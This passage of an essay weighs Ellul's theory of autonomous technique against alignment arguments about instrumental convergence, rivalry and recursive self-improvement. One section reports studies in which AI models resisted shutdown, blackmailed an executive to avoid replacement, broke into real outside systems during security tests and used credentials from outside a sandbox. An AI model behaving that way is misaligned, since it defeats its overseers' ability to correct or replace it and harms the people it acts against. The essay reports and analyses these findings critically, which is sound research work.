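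The exception is an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Tarsney expects most maximisers to find such a chance tempting unless their other prospects are already very good or the downsides are very large. We could therefore learn little from the thesis about an AI with many strong competitors, and more about one that could overpower everybody else. He also notes that an agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. If several friends would each accept whatever pizza another suggested, each would have complete power over the order.

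That leaves a narrower thesis than Bostrom's. A capable agent with unknown goals has some reason to keep useful options, and may have a strong reason to take control if it can do so with little effort or risk. Whether a real system would do so depends on its values, and Tarsney doesn't assume those are random.

### Tests of shutdown and self-preservation

Experiments can help with that question if they distinguish subgoals from other causes of behavior. Behavior that serves a subgoal should stop when it no longer helps achieve the goal. A trained habit may continue even when it is useless, and further training may remove it. Behavior caused by confusion should stop once the instructions are clear.

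Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave AI models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models learned that the computer would shut down before they could finish. Several sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when instructed not to. In some conditions they did so in up to 97 per cent of runs. The rate varied with how clear the instruction to allow the shutdown was and how much the prompt suggested a threat to their survival.

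Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, suspected that the models were unsure which instruction took priority, finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they told the models explicitly that allowing shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. So confusion explains much of this result. The convergence argument would still be relevant even if the models were only trying to finish their work, since Omohundro's robot also resists shutdown only so that it can play chess. Unlike the chess robot, though, the models would give up the task when they understood that they should.

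Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, tested 16 models as email assistants at a fictional company. The models received information that the company planned to replace them and that the executive responsible had a secret they could use against him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The scenario left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, so these figures don't show how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use.

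In one variation, which is more informative than the headline figures, the models learned that their replacement would pursue the same goal, and many still resorted to blackmail. On Bostrom's account, an agent loses most of its reason to preserve itself if its successor has the same goal. Blackmail in this version looks more like a habit, possibly picked up from the many human stories in which characters fight to survive. The models may also have treated the situation as fiction. When the experimenters asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test.

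### Evidence from newer models

The models in those experiments are now old, and developers have since had real incidents to study. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

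Confusion partly explains the models' behaviour, since they had been told something false, but they also had evidence that it was false. Breaking into systems was part of the assigned exercise, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether agents with very different goals would all seek the same kind of access. A habit of persisting with a task is a better explanation. The lack of concealment also supports this explanation, since an agent protecting a plan from its overseers would often have a reason to hide it. But four cases are too few to show that such agents don't exist.

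*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports on a later test in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep a program isolated. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

A newer and more capable model showed much less of this behaviour, which suggests that capability alone does not produce it and that developers can train much of it away. This is consistent with Omohundro's definition of a drive, which allows for tendencies that somebody has explicitly counteracted. But the definition predicts little about a system whose developers are trying to counteract them. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says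 this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines snapshots of one model, OLMo-3, from different points in its training, because comparing finished models makes it hard to tell when a tendency began. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers give the model six kinds of task based on the classic convergent subgoals. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers calculate how often the score exceeds 0.5. This design can show whether high-scoring responses become more common during training that directly rewards only correct answers. But it measures what the model writes, and a model could describe a plan for avoiding shutdown without being disposed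 to carry it out.

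## Does rivalry drive technical growth, or does technique feed itself?

The instrumental convergence argument assumes that somebody will build very capable machines, but it doesn't explain why they would, or why they would hurry. The race models explain this by rivalry and Ellul by the growth of technique itself, though *The Technological Society* supports both explanations.

Ellul writes that anyone who keeps to traditional or moral methods must compete with a power "against which there is no efficacious defense". Many of his examples come from war and politics. He says better military technique let Hitler's army hold out for three years against an enemy about five times as strong. He thinks propaganda can only be answered with more propaganda, since appeals to culture or religion are useless against it. He concludes, "Only a technical force can be opposed to a technical force." Merton argues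 in the foreword that as dictatorships gain power through efficient control, democracies must use some version of the same methods or fall behind. These are all race arguments, because people adopt a method when an opponent has it and would have less reason to adopt it if the opponent gave it up.

Yet Ellul also describes capitalism as a brake on technique. A company needs years to recover the cost of a machine, so it can't afford a new one every time an engineer designs something better. Companies therefore buy the patents on new machines but never use the machines. Sometimes they buy and destroy machines already in use, as happened at a large English glass factory in 1933. Ellul concludes that technique advances at its own pace, that capitalism cannot keep up, and that technique will eventually crush it.

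The unused patents are better evidence for rivalry than for Ellul's conclusion. Suppose a company with a market to itself earns $10 million a year from its old machines. New ones would raise this to $12 million but cost $5 million a year. The company would be spending $5 million to gain $2 million, so it leaves the patent unused. A newcomer who owned the patent could take the whole market, earning $12 million for the same $5 million, and so would build the machines. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist generally gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because part of what the monopolist earns from it replaces profits it already had.

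The Soviet Union is another difficulty for Ellul. Its leaders wanted technical progress as much as anyone, and its factories had no shareholders to protect. But factory managers had to meet output targets and faced no competitors, so they often avoided new methods that might interrupt production. The country did have a competitor in rockets and fighter aircraft, and it built excellent ones.

### What remains without competitors

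Much of Ellul's account would still apply under a single world government with no enemies and only one company in every industry. Engineers would still try to improve things, one technique would still make others possible, and polluted rivers would still need cleaning. Ellul also describes a pressure that doesn't depend on rivals, an idea he takes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Techniques use up wood, coal, oil and even water, so people need new inventions just to make up for what the old ones have consumed. Ellul also says that technique repays a country's investment a hundredfold, which leaves more money for the next round of research.

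Demand would not disappear either, since patients would want the new operation whether or not a foreign hospital offered it. But of the three rewards Ellul says research must bring, only money would keep most of its force, because prestige and military strength matter mainly relative to what others have.

The world government could refuse an efficient method without losing to a rival. A weaver who refuses the power loom when her neighbours have it goes out of business. If nobody has it, she is only poorer than she might have been, and she may think quieter work is worth the lost income. Ellul could reply that people who believe in progress would never choose this. That may be true, but then their beliefs would be holding them to technique, and people can change their beliefs without first defeating a rival. So without competition, self-augmentation survives as a strong tendency, but automatism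 loses most of its necessity, because Ellul's main reason for thinking that nobody can refuse an efficient method is that anyone who refuses it will lose to those who adopt it.

### Competition as the mechanism

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that economic and military competition confines societies to largely fixed technical paths. Dafoe, who was the founding director of GovAI and later joined Google DeepMind, calls this *military–economic adaptationism*. The historian Lynn White had written that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to enter. Dafoe answered in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

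Many groups can ignore a new technology or use it as they please until one group uses it to become richer or stronger. The others must then eventually copy that group or lose resources to it. Dafoe describes this as several levels of selection. Psychology and culture settle local matters, such as what one workshop decides to build. A way of life that spreads widely needs resources, so it faces economic and eventually military competition. He places the natural environment above these levels, because a society could defeat every rival and still be unable to sustain itself.

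Dafoe also uses the theory to explain why scholars disagree about determinism. Those who study a few engineers closely find rival designs, accidents and dead ends, and conclude that people choose their technology, while those who study centuries find steady trends and conclude that people have little choice. Dafoe thinks both can be right at their own scale. He compares them to scientists who study water, where wind and thrown stones explain the ripples but the Moon explains the tides. An observer who noticed the Moon's link to the tides would have been right long before anyone could explain it. Likewise, wars are rare in any one engineer's working life but common over several centuries. People also prepare for wars that never come, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than learn from a crash.

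Dafoe's account improves on Ellul's because it makes a prediction that could fail. A society sheltered from competition should be able to do without an efficient technology, but should have to adopt it once it is exposed to competition. Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. They brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 American steamships arrived, and their commander demonstrated what their cannon could do to the shore. Within about fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

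Dafoe exaggerated when he told 80,000 Hours that the Japanese had forgotten how to make firearms, since farmers kept matchlock guns to drive animals off their crops. But Japanese guns improved very little, while European ones improved a great deal during a long series of wars. In the same period, Japanese farmers bred better silkworms, and merchants in Osaka organised one of the world's first futures markets, in rice. Foreign rivalry can't explain these advances. Competition between merchants and between the shogun's domains may explain some of them, so Japan doesn't show what happens without any competition. It does suggest that a technique stagnates when people stop competing in the activity it serves, even while other techniques advance.

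Dafoe's other example is less convincing. Britain once had many small local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its tradition of local democracy. Dafoe says they lasted until the Second World War made them too expensive and the country adopted a national grid, but Parliament had ordered the grid in 1926. Shortages during the First World War had strengthened the case for it, but so had the wish for cheaper electricity.

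A deeper limitation is that competition can select only from technologies that already exist. Dafoe points out that the main ideas behind neural networks, the kind of program today's AI relies on, were available long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. The cheap computing came largely from graphics chips that companies had developed for video games. Those companies were competing fiercely for players, not to build AI. Ellul's claim that techniques combine in ways nobody planned describes this better than a theory of military and economic pressure does. Rivalry does explain why so many companies then rushed to exploit the combination.

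Dafoe also concedes that military competition is much weaker than it used to be, although warnings about national security still persuade governments. His theory therefore predicts more freedom for a country today than for Japan in 1853, at least in matters its government does not consider security issues.

Ted Kaczynski, Ellul's most notorious reader, proposes another mechanism in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). He argues that natural selection among "self-propagating systems", such as states and corporations, favours those that pursue short-term advantage with little regard for the long term. This resembles Hendrycks's later argument about AI systems. But Kaczynski also expects a small number of global systems to end up with most of the power, and selection is weak among so few competitors.

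### An equation for research

Dafoe's theory leaves open how much technique would grow if it had only itself to build on. Economists who study growth have an equation that makes this question precise:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta L A^{\varphi}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\theta$ is a constant. The left-hand side is how fast technology improves. The exponent $\varphi$ describes how existing technology affects the search for more. If $\varphi$ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier. If it is negative, researchers have already made the easy discoveries and the remaining ones are harder. If it is zero, the two effects cancel out.

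Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $\theta L A^{\varphi-1}$. Ellul's second law requires exponential growth, which means a constant growth rate. When $L$ is constant, that happens only if $\varphi = 1$. If $\varphi$ is 0.5, each discovery still helps with later ones, but not enough to keep the growth rate from falling.

Now suppose technology supplies the labour, so that $L$ rises in proportion to $A$. This adds 1 to the exponent and makes the growth rate proportional to $A^{\varphi}$, so the rate increases over time whenever $\varphi$ is above 0. The table shows how many years each doubling of $A$ would take if technology initially improved by 5 per cent a year.

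| Research labour | $\varphi$ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 16.6 | 23.4 | 33.1 |
| Rises with $A$ | 0 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Rises with $A$ | 0.5 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 5.9 |

Discoveries are equally hard to make in the second and fourth rows. Growth slows in one and accelerates in the other only because of where the labour comes from. (In the fourth row, technology would become infinite after 40 years. Nothing real can do that, so energy, materials or something else would run short first.)

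The history of computer chips gives an idea of the size of $\varphi$. For decades, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) found that each doubling now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, even though Moore's law is a favourite example of technology that advances by itself.

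Their data run from 1971 to 2014, when density doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled a little over four times. To keep growth steady, $L$ has to rise in proportion to $A^{1-\varphi}$, so $1-\varphi$ is about 4/21, or 0.2, and $\varphi$ is about 0.8. The equation implies that if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, density would have increased about a thousandfold over those 43 years, instead of about two millionfold.

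This is a rough estimate because it assumes that $\varphi$ never changed. A thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings, so a fixed group of researchers building on their own earlier results could have produced nearly half of the 21 doublings. That is more than we would expect if rivalry alone drove growth. The remaining doublings depended on companies hiring more and more people.

Chipmakers hired more researchers partly because better chips sold well and paid for more research, which fits Ellul's remark about technique repaying investment. They also did so partly because they feared one another. In 1987 American chipmakers and the US government set up a joint research consortium, Sematech, after Japanese firms had taken much of their market. The equation can't separate these causes because it takes the amount of labour, $L$, as given, and both rivalry and self-feeding growth can raise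 $L$.

### AI that helps to build AI

Technology that supplies its own research labour was until recently only a theoretical case, but AI companies now describe something like it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25 per cent in October 2024, 50 per cent by the autumn of 2025 and 75 per cent in 2026, with human developers reviewing the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

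If the fourth row of the table described these companies, their progress should be speeding up. Google has looked for this, and one heading in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." The next finding is that parts of the work are becoming automated but humans remain involved. According to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), Google says in the report that AI agents now write most of its production code and fix bugs, but a person must still review each change before it goes in.

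Others at the company sounded more excited. The co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Google was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网. The same article quotes the head of Gemini's recursive self-improvement work, who wrote that teams refining new models had begun asking for time on Argon, the new model, instead of chips. In late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

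These statements conflict less than they seem to. AI can help scientists design, train and debug its successors without making progress accelerate. Coding is also only part of research. The Decoder reports that Google finished one complex task, moving old code to a new system, six times faster than a year earlier. Suppose researchers spend 30 per cent of their time on coding and AI makes all of it six times faster. The same research would then take 75 per cent of the time, so it would go a third faster. Even if coding took no time, research would be only 43 per cent faster.

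The chip figures suggest another explanation. When $\varphi$ is below 1, research effort has to keep rising to hold the growth rate steady. If AI supplied most of that increase, it would be a major factor in the lab's progress without speeding it up. Google's finding therefore counts against a runaway process up to October but doesn't show that AI contributes little. Both parties also had something to gain, since the head of a laboratory likes to describe its progress as remarkable, and a safety report is more reassuring if it finds no acceleration.

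The work humans still do matters more than the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic describes three levels of responsibility. A junior employee fixes a button that doesn't work, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next. If AI took over only the first level, human judgement would soon become the bottleneck, and adding millions of AI workers would not help much.

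Chips may be a tighter limit than people, because researchers need them to run experiments. Suppose the supply of chips is fixed and a 1 per cent increase in labour raises research output by only $\alpha$ per cent, because the extra workers have to share the chips. $L$ in the equation then becomes $L^{\alpha}$, and if AI supplies the labour, growth accelerates only when $\varphi + \alpha$ is more than 1. With $\varphi$ at 0.5 and machines doing all the research, growth would slow down if $\alpha$ were 0.3 and speed up if it were 0.6. Nobody has a reliable estimate of $\alpha$ for AI research. An AI model that chose experiments well would loosen the limit by getting more out of each chip.

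Someone also has to buy the chips, and rivalry gives companies a reason to do so. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that Google declared a "code red" in late 2022, when OpenAI's ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business. According to 凤凰网, Brin has since used his influence as co-founder to direct resources to the projects he thinks most effective, and has pressed the company to take recursive self-improvement more seriously. So if Google's technology has begun to drive its own growth, this is partly because an executive chose to pursue that goal.

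### Scientific publishing as a test

AI research may be unusual because so many rich companies compete in it. Ellul's claim that technical solutions create problems that need more technique should also hold in less competitive fields, and scientific publishing is a good place to test it.

AI makes papers quicker to write, but somebody still has to check them. Many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers on a website called arXiv, where moderators check them briefly before they appear. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October the site limited each person to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, a record at the time, according to *Submissions to preprint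 server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026).

That is a rise of 4.4 per cent in a month, compared with the roughly 3 per cent a month needed to double in two years. The limit had no visible effect on the total. However, one month is very little evidence, and a limit of two papers a month doesn't affect the many scientists who submit one or two.

The case confirms that a technical solution can create a new problem, but it gives less support to Ellul's further claim that only technique can solve such problems. A more efficient moderator, perhaps an AI one, would have been a technical solution, whereas a limit is closer to a refusal because it leaves papers unread that somebody could have processed. Ellul might answer that rationing is a technique of organisation, but that would again make his claim impossible to refute.

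Rivalry also explains part of this growth. Scientists compete for jobs and grants, and committees often count publications, so a researcher who takes twice as long over each paper may lose a post to someone who doesn't. AI reduced the work needed to produce a paper, and competition gave scientists a reason to spend the time saved on more papers instead of better ones or a shorter week. If AI alone is responsible, the output of scientists with secure jobs should have risen about as much as everyone else's, but if competition is responsible, the growth should be greatest among people still looking for a post.

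### How to tell the two drivers apart

A monopoly comes closest to a natural experiment, because its staff can keep inventing even though it has few competitors. The American telephone company AT&T was in this position for much of the twentieth century. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947 and produced the mathematical theory of information the following year. In the 1930s, a Bell Labs engineer had built a working answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape, but AT&T kept it off the market because managers feared that people would make fewer calls if a machine could record what they said.

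So invention continued without much rivalry, while adoption depended on whether the company wanted the result. Rivalry still contributed to the invention, since wartime work on radar had taught physicists a great deal about the materials that went into the transistor. Google seems to have repeated the pattern. It announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 and had still not put it on general release when ChatGPT appeared eighteen months later. Google's researchers had developed the technology, and a competitor's success changed what the company did with it.

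Similar comparisons could test the two explanations of AI progress. If rivalry is the main driver, a laboratory should spend less and release models more slowly when its closest competitor drops out or when a rule binds all laboratories equally. If technique mostly feeds itself, the pace inside the laboratory should hardly change. Release dates alone would not distinguish the two explanations, because a company can stop selling new models while its researchers carry on as before.

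Recursive self-improvement needs a different test, which an AI company could run today. The company would keep the number of human researchers and the supply of chips constant in one research group, give the group each new model as it became available, and record how long each successive improvement took. Steadily shorter intervals would mean that AI was doing enough of the research to speed up progress without extra money or people.

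## Does the autonomy lie in systems or in agents?

People make the decisions at almost every step of technology's growth, whether rivalry or technique itself does more to drive it. Engineers design chips, managers buy them, and at Google a person must review each change an AI agent makes to the code. Anyone who calls technology autonomous therefore has to explain how it can have a direction of its own. Alignment writers have a simple answer for one kind of technology, since a machine that pursued a goal would have a direction in much the way a person does. Ellul could not use this answer because he did not believe that machines, or technique as a whole, had goals.

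### What Ellul attributes to the whole

In 1977 Ellul wrote that the technological system is "embodied, of course, in the technicians". He accepts that people carry out the operations and that technique has no will apart from theirs, and denies only that their wishes decide where the whole process goes. In his 1954 book, he compares a person to a catalyst, and then to a slug in a slot machine, which starts the operation without taking part in it.

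Ellul gives his reason in the foreword to the American edition, where he says he believes in "a collective sociological reality, which is independent of the individual". Marriage statistics show what this might mean. A statistician can predict roughly how many couples will marry next year without knowing who they are, and any one couple could call off the wedding without spoiling the forecast. But the total still depends on the couples collectively, since there would be no marriages to count if they all called it off. Ellul accepts this too, because he says his own forecast will fail if enough people recognise the threat and decide to resist it.

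Ellul thinks technique can be autonomous within limits. He compares it to a sovereign state, which cannot do whatever it pleases but is still in a different position from a colony. Governments can halt technical progress for a time, and a shortage of money can block it, but he maintains that "its reason for functioning and growing comes from nowhere else".

In the earlier book, Ellul seems to go further when he says that every technical means "conceals in itself a finality which cannot be evaded", although he later denies that the system has any objective. The two statements are compatible if "finality" refers to what a means is suited for. Someone who owns only a knife will tend to cut things, because a knife is suited to cutting, but the knife itself has no aim. On this reading, Ellul holds that people supply all the intentions, while the means available to them determine the overall direction.

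### A word that becomes an actor

The American historian Leo Marx thought this way of talking was dangerous. In his view, "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." The Frailest Thing, a blog on technology and society, contrasts his 2010 essay on the history of the word "technology" with Ellul's view. Marx argued that the word caught on because older terms such as "machinery" and "the useful arts" no longer described systems like the railways, which combined equipment with companies, workers and rules. A word that covers so much is easy to mistake for the name of a thing with its own powers. People then say that technology is changing their lives, and stop asking who decided on the changes.

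His objection is partly political. If technology is responsible for a factory closure, the owners aren't, and the workers have nobody to argue with.

One way to test the charge is to rewrite Ellul's sentences with people as their subjects, as Heystee (2023) tries to do in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*. Where Ellul has technique performing some action, Heystee writes about people performing technical operations. Heystee thinks that Ellul only seems to *hypostatise* technique, or treat an abstraction as a thing that exists separately.

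This often works well. "Technique requires mass amusement" becomes "planners provided entertainment because crowded cities were hard to live in without it", which a historian could check. But Heystee admits that such rewriting is not always possible, especially for claims about autonomy. Ellul's claim that technique tolerates no outside judgement would have to become something like "technicians ignore moral objections to their work". A historian could check that too, and it is often false. Ellul's later book mentions scientists in the 1970s who called for a halt to research because of its possible consequences. So Marx's criticism barely affects most of Ellul's examples, but it is a serious problem for the conclusion he draws from them.

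### Explaining things by what they are good for

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made a more technical objection in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983). He was mainly criticising Marxists and sociologists, but his argument also applies to Ellul. It concerns *functional explanations*, which explain something by its useful effects. Biologists can say that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, since natural selection explains how this useful effect led to more animals with hearts. Elster thought social scientists often use this kind of explanation without identifying a mechanism comparable to natural selection.

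He set out the conditions for a functional explanation of a social practice. The practice must have a certain effect, and the effect must benefit some group. The people involved must neither intend the effect nor recognise that the practice causes it. Finally, the effect must sustain the practice by a chain of causes that passes through the group. Writers tend to show that a practice is useful to somebody and then assume the last condition.

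Ellul does this with leisure, which he calls "the respiratory function of the system". He thinks people find it unbearable to have no real choices at work, and that weekend trips, holidays and television give them enough of an illusion of freedom to carry on. This may well describe what holidays do, but it doesn't explain why people have them. French workers gained a legal right to two weeks' paid holiday in 1936, after a wave of strikes. The strikers wanted rest and had the power to demand it. For Ellul's explanation to work, the calming effect of holidays would also have to help keep holidays in place, perhaps because employers found that rested workers caused less trouble and so stopped opposing the law.

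The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended functional explanations in Marxism, replied that people can have good evidence for such an explanation before they know how it works. Naturalists knew that animals were well suited to their surroundings long before Darwin explained why. This is a fair point, but the naturalists had thousands of species to compare. Ellul would need many societies in which a practice appeared when, and only when, it would benefit technique. He has only one technical civilisation to study, which he believes is absorbing all the others.

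Winner avoids the problem because his examples are not functional explanations in Elster's sense. The managers of a power company who persuade households to buy electric heaters know what they are doing and why. Every step has an ordinary motive like this, but nobody intends the total result, a country whose people have come to want what its power stations can supply.

Selection, by contrast, can supply the feedback that Elster asks for. If firms with a certain practice outlast firms without it, the practice will become common even if no manager understands its advantages. But this works only where there are several competing variants, as there can be among techniques, firms and countries. A single worldwide technical system has no rivals to outlast, so selection can explain why efficient components spread through it, but not why the system as a whole would behave in ways that preserve it.

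### Is control already lost?

Heystee uses Ellul to argue that AI safety writers have misunderstood the danger. They warn that a future machine might get out of control, but Heystee thinks technology already is out of control, in the sense that it behaves in a way "counter to human interests and/or purposes" and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again. Heystee does not call it "rogue", because that word suggests an enemy, and most people willingly help technique along.

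The argument is that a technological society is organised for maximum efficiency rather than any human end, so "we may reasonably call it out-of-control". However, being organised for human ends is different from being under human control. A train with failed brakes may still be taking its passengers where they want to go. Nobody organised the River Rhône for human ends, yet engineers control much of its flow with dams. To tell whether something is under control, we need to know whether it would change if people wanted it to, and how many of them would have to want it.

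Heystee's definition also requires technology to act against human interests. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people contribute willingly because technique seems to give them more power to pursue their own ends. If they get much of what they want, technology is acting against their interests only if their wants are a poor guide to those interests. Heystee thinks they are, because schools and other institutions encourage people to choose ends that suit technique. That could be right, but supporting it requires some evidence of what people would want otherwise. Winner proposes that people give up a device for a while and see whether they miss it, which would be one way to get such evidence.

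The evidence that nobody can regain control is even weaker. Heystee repeats Ellul's claim that nuclear energy could not have developed without the bomb, although physicists had a working reactor before the bomb. In a footnote, Heystee also accepts that society could change direction if enough people rejected technique, so control isn't lost, though it may be very difficult to exercise.

One of Heystee's three complaints about Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety is that they imagine the threat as a particular machine. This is a good criticism of some of their remedies, since Bostrom's proposals to confine a superintelligence would do nothing about a society in which, as Heystee puts it, there is "no machine that we could switch off". But Heystee is willing to accept their judgement about the dangers of a superintelligence, so the two sides describe separate dangers, and both could exist.

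Another complaint is that these writers assume people can still steer AI development. They do think so, even though they recognize the pressure for efficiency. Heystee notes that the Center's own report predicts this pressure will guide AI development, even at the expense of safety.

The last complaint is that AI safety writers put the loss of control in the future. Azaïs, in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, goes further and argues that the story of a rebellious machine hides the technical system's existing independence by turning it into science fiction. Yet the essay opens by quoting the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI research. The letter's signatories wrote that AI laboratories were already "locked in an out-of-control race", and also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them. They evidently saw no conflict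 between fearing the race and fearing the machines. The public might still have noticed only the more exciting fear, that of the machines, but Azaïs would need surveys to show that.

### Ellul on machines that think

Ellul would not have worried about nonhuman minds. In the 1977 book, he dismisses talk of a machine that lives and thinks as "infantile anthropocentrism". He says a person has to set the computer's objective, write its program and collect its data, and the computer cannot respond well to events the programmer did not foresee. He also thinks making a decision is different from solving a problem, because people have to act on incomplete information in a world that is not rational. His example is the panic that blocked the French army's movements in 1940, which he says no calculation could have measured in advance.

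Some of his evidence came from the computers of the time. He reported that translation programs produced gibberish, that chess-playing machines were "still in the realm of fancy", and that theorem-proving programs had proved only theorems that mathematicians already knew. These examples no longer support his argument, because computers now produce usable translations, beat every human chess player and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. They also handle many situations that no programmer foresaw, because they learn from examples instead of following instructions written for each case.

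Ellul later put more weight on feelings. *Normativity and Productivism* (Seron and Fynes, 2026), a paper on AI sign language translation, summarises his argument from *The Technological Bluff*, his last major book on the subject. In this summary, Ellul argues that a computer cannot be truly intelligent because it has no imagination or spontaneity, and no dreams, fears or desires to provoke it to think. This is harder to test, but it doesn't affect the alignment argument much, because a machine could be dangerously good at prediction and planning without feeling fear.

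Ellul had been less dismissive in 1954, when he expected electronic brains to reach "an intellectual power of which man is incapable". He may have meant only that they would calculate better than people, which he never denied.

Ellul's main argument doesn't require computers to think. He says that before computers, the large technical systems grew up with few connections between them, and people could link them only through slow and rigid institutions. Computers let an air traffic network or a city's water, power and housing services exchange information continuously, and together they act as a kind of nervous system for technique. Ellul sees no rivalry between people and computers here, because no human organisation had ever been able to do this job. A review in Chronicles quotes his later view that computers had allowed technique to escape for good "from control by the human will", which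 would require them only to pass messages.

If machines could think and had final goals, however, they might end technique's autonomy. A superintelligence that valued only paperclips would judge every method by the number of paperclips it produced, and would abandon even the most efficient car factory in the world. All technique would then serve a purpose from outside it, though not a human one. Ellul says technique has not served an outside purpose since the eighteenth century. Azaïs similarly argues that a truly autonomous AI would no longer be technics, because a technique is by definition an operation for obtaining some result. Bostrom's catastrophe is therefore different in kind from Ellul's, in which no goal governs any method.

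A highly capable machine with no goals of its own would fit Ellul's theory better. It would do whatever its users and their competitors rewarded, and people would have less and less to do with the result. But it might weaken his claim that technique lacks feedback. Ellul thought only a person could carry information about a technique's side effects back to the point where the process starts. If an AI could do this, and the people in charge let it act on what it found, technique would have that feedback.

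### Keeping the goal or keeping going

Winner's organisations and Bostrom's agents can look very similar from outside because both gather resources and remove threats to their existence. The table compares Winner's five patterns of reverse adaptation with the convergent subgoals they most resemble.

| Pattern in Winner's systems | Closest convergent subgoal | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling suppliers, prices and markets | Resource acquisition | Closely |
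| Controlling regulators | Self-preservation | Closely, since both reduce the risk of outside correction |
| Finding a new mission | Self-preservation | Partly, because the system survives by giving up its goal |
| Shaping people's needs | Resource acquisition | Partly, because the system secures its income by changing what other people want |
| Finding or creating a crisis | Resource acquisition and self-preservation | Partly, because it works only if outsiders accept that there is a crisis |

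Two of Bostrom's subgoals, better reasoning and better technology, have no counterpart among Winner's patterns, although Winner's organisations often pursue both. The important difference is that a convergent agent protects its final goal, whereas an organisation that has undergone reverse adaptation will replace its goal if that helps it survive. The agent values its own survival mainly as a means of achieving its goal.

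To test for this difference, suppose that a foundation set up to cure a particular disease receives two offers. A donor will double its budget if it switches to a different disease. A rival laboratory, which is twice as likely to find the cure, will take over the work if the foundation closes. An agent whose final goal was the cure would reject the donor's offer and accept the laboratory's, while a reverse-adapted foundation would do the opposite.

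An observer applying the test would have to check how the donor's money was spent, because an agent might accept it and secretly spend it on the original disease. The foundation's real goal may also have been to survive all along. In that case it would be an agent with a stable goal, and the cure would have been only a way to raise funds.

A foundation may change its purpose to survive simply because its managers want to keep their jobs. The stable goals would then belong to the managers rather than the foundation. To rule this out, someone would have to look inside the organisation. If new managers with secure jobs elsewhere were happy to close the foundation, it would be misleading to say that the foundation itself wanted to survive. If successive managers refused to close it, whatever their personal interests, there would be a better case for attributing the tendency to the organisation.

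Lynch and colleagues made AI models something like the laboratory's offer in their blackmail experiment. Many models resisted replacement even by a system with the same goal. In this respect they behaved more like Winner's organisations than Bostrom's agents.

### Processes that work with almost any agents

Some alignment researchers have come close to Ellul's view that a process can have a direction regardless of who takes part. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the idea of a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which reliably leads to a certain outcome and depends very little on which agents are involved or how they work. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Someone has to lead, but the leader can change along the way.

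In Critch's main example, which is more worrying, companies begin to use AI to help their managers, and the ones that automate most do best. Others copy them, until companies run almost entirely by machines are trading mainly with one another. They become extremely good at producing things, but what they produce has less and less to do with human wellbeing. Eventually they use up resources that people need to live and machines do not. A chief executive who objected would lose business to a company whose chief executive didn't.

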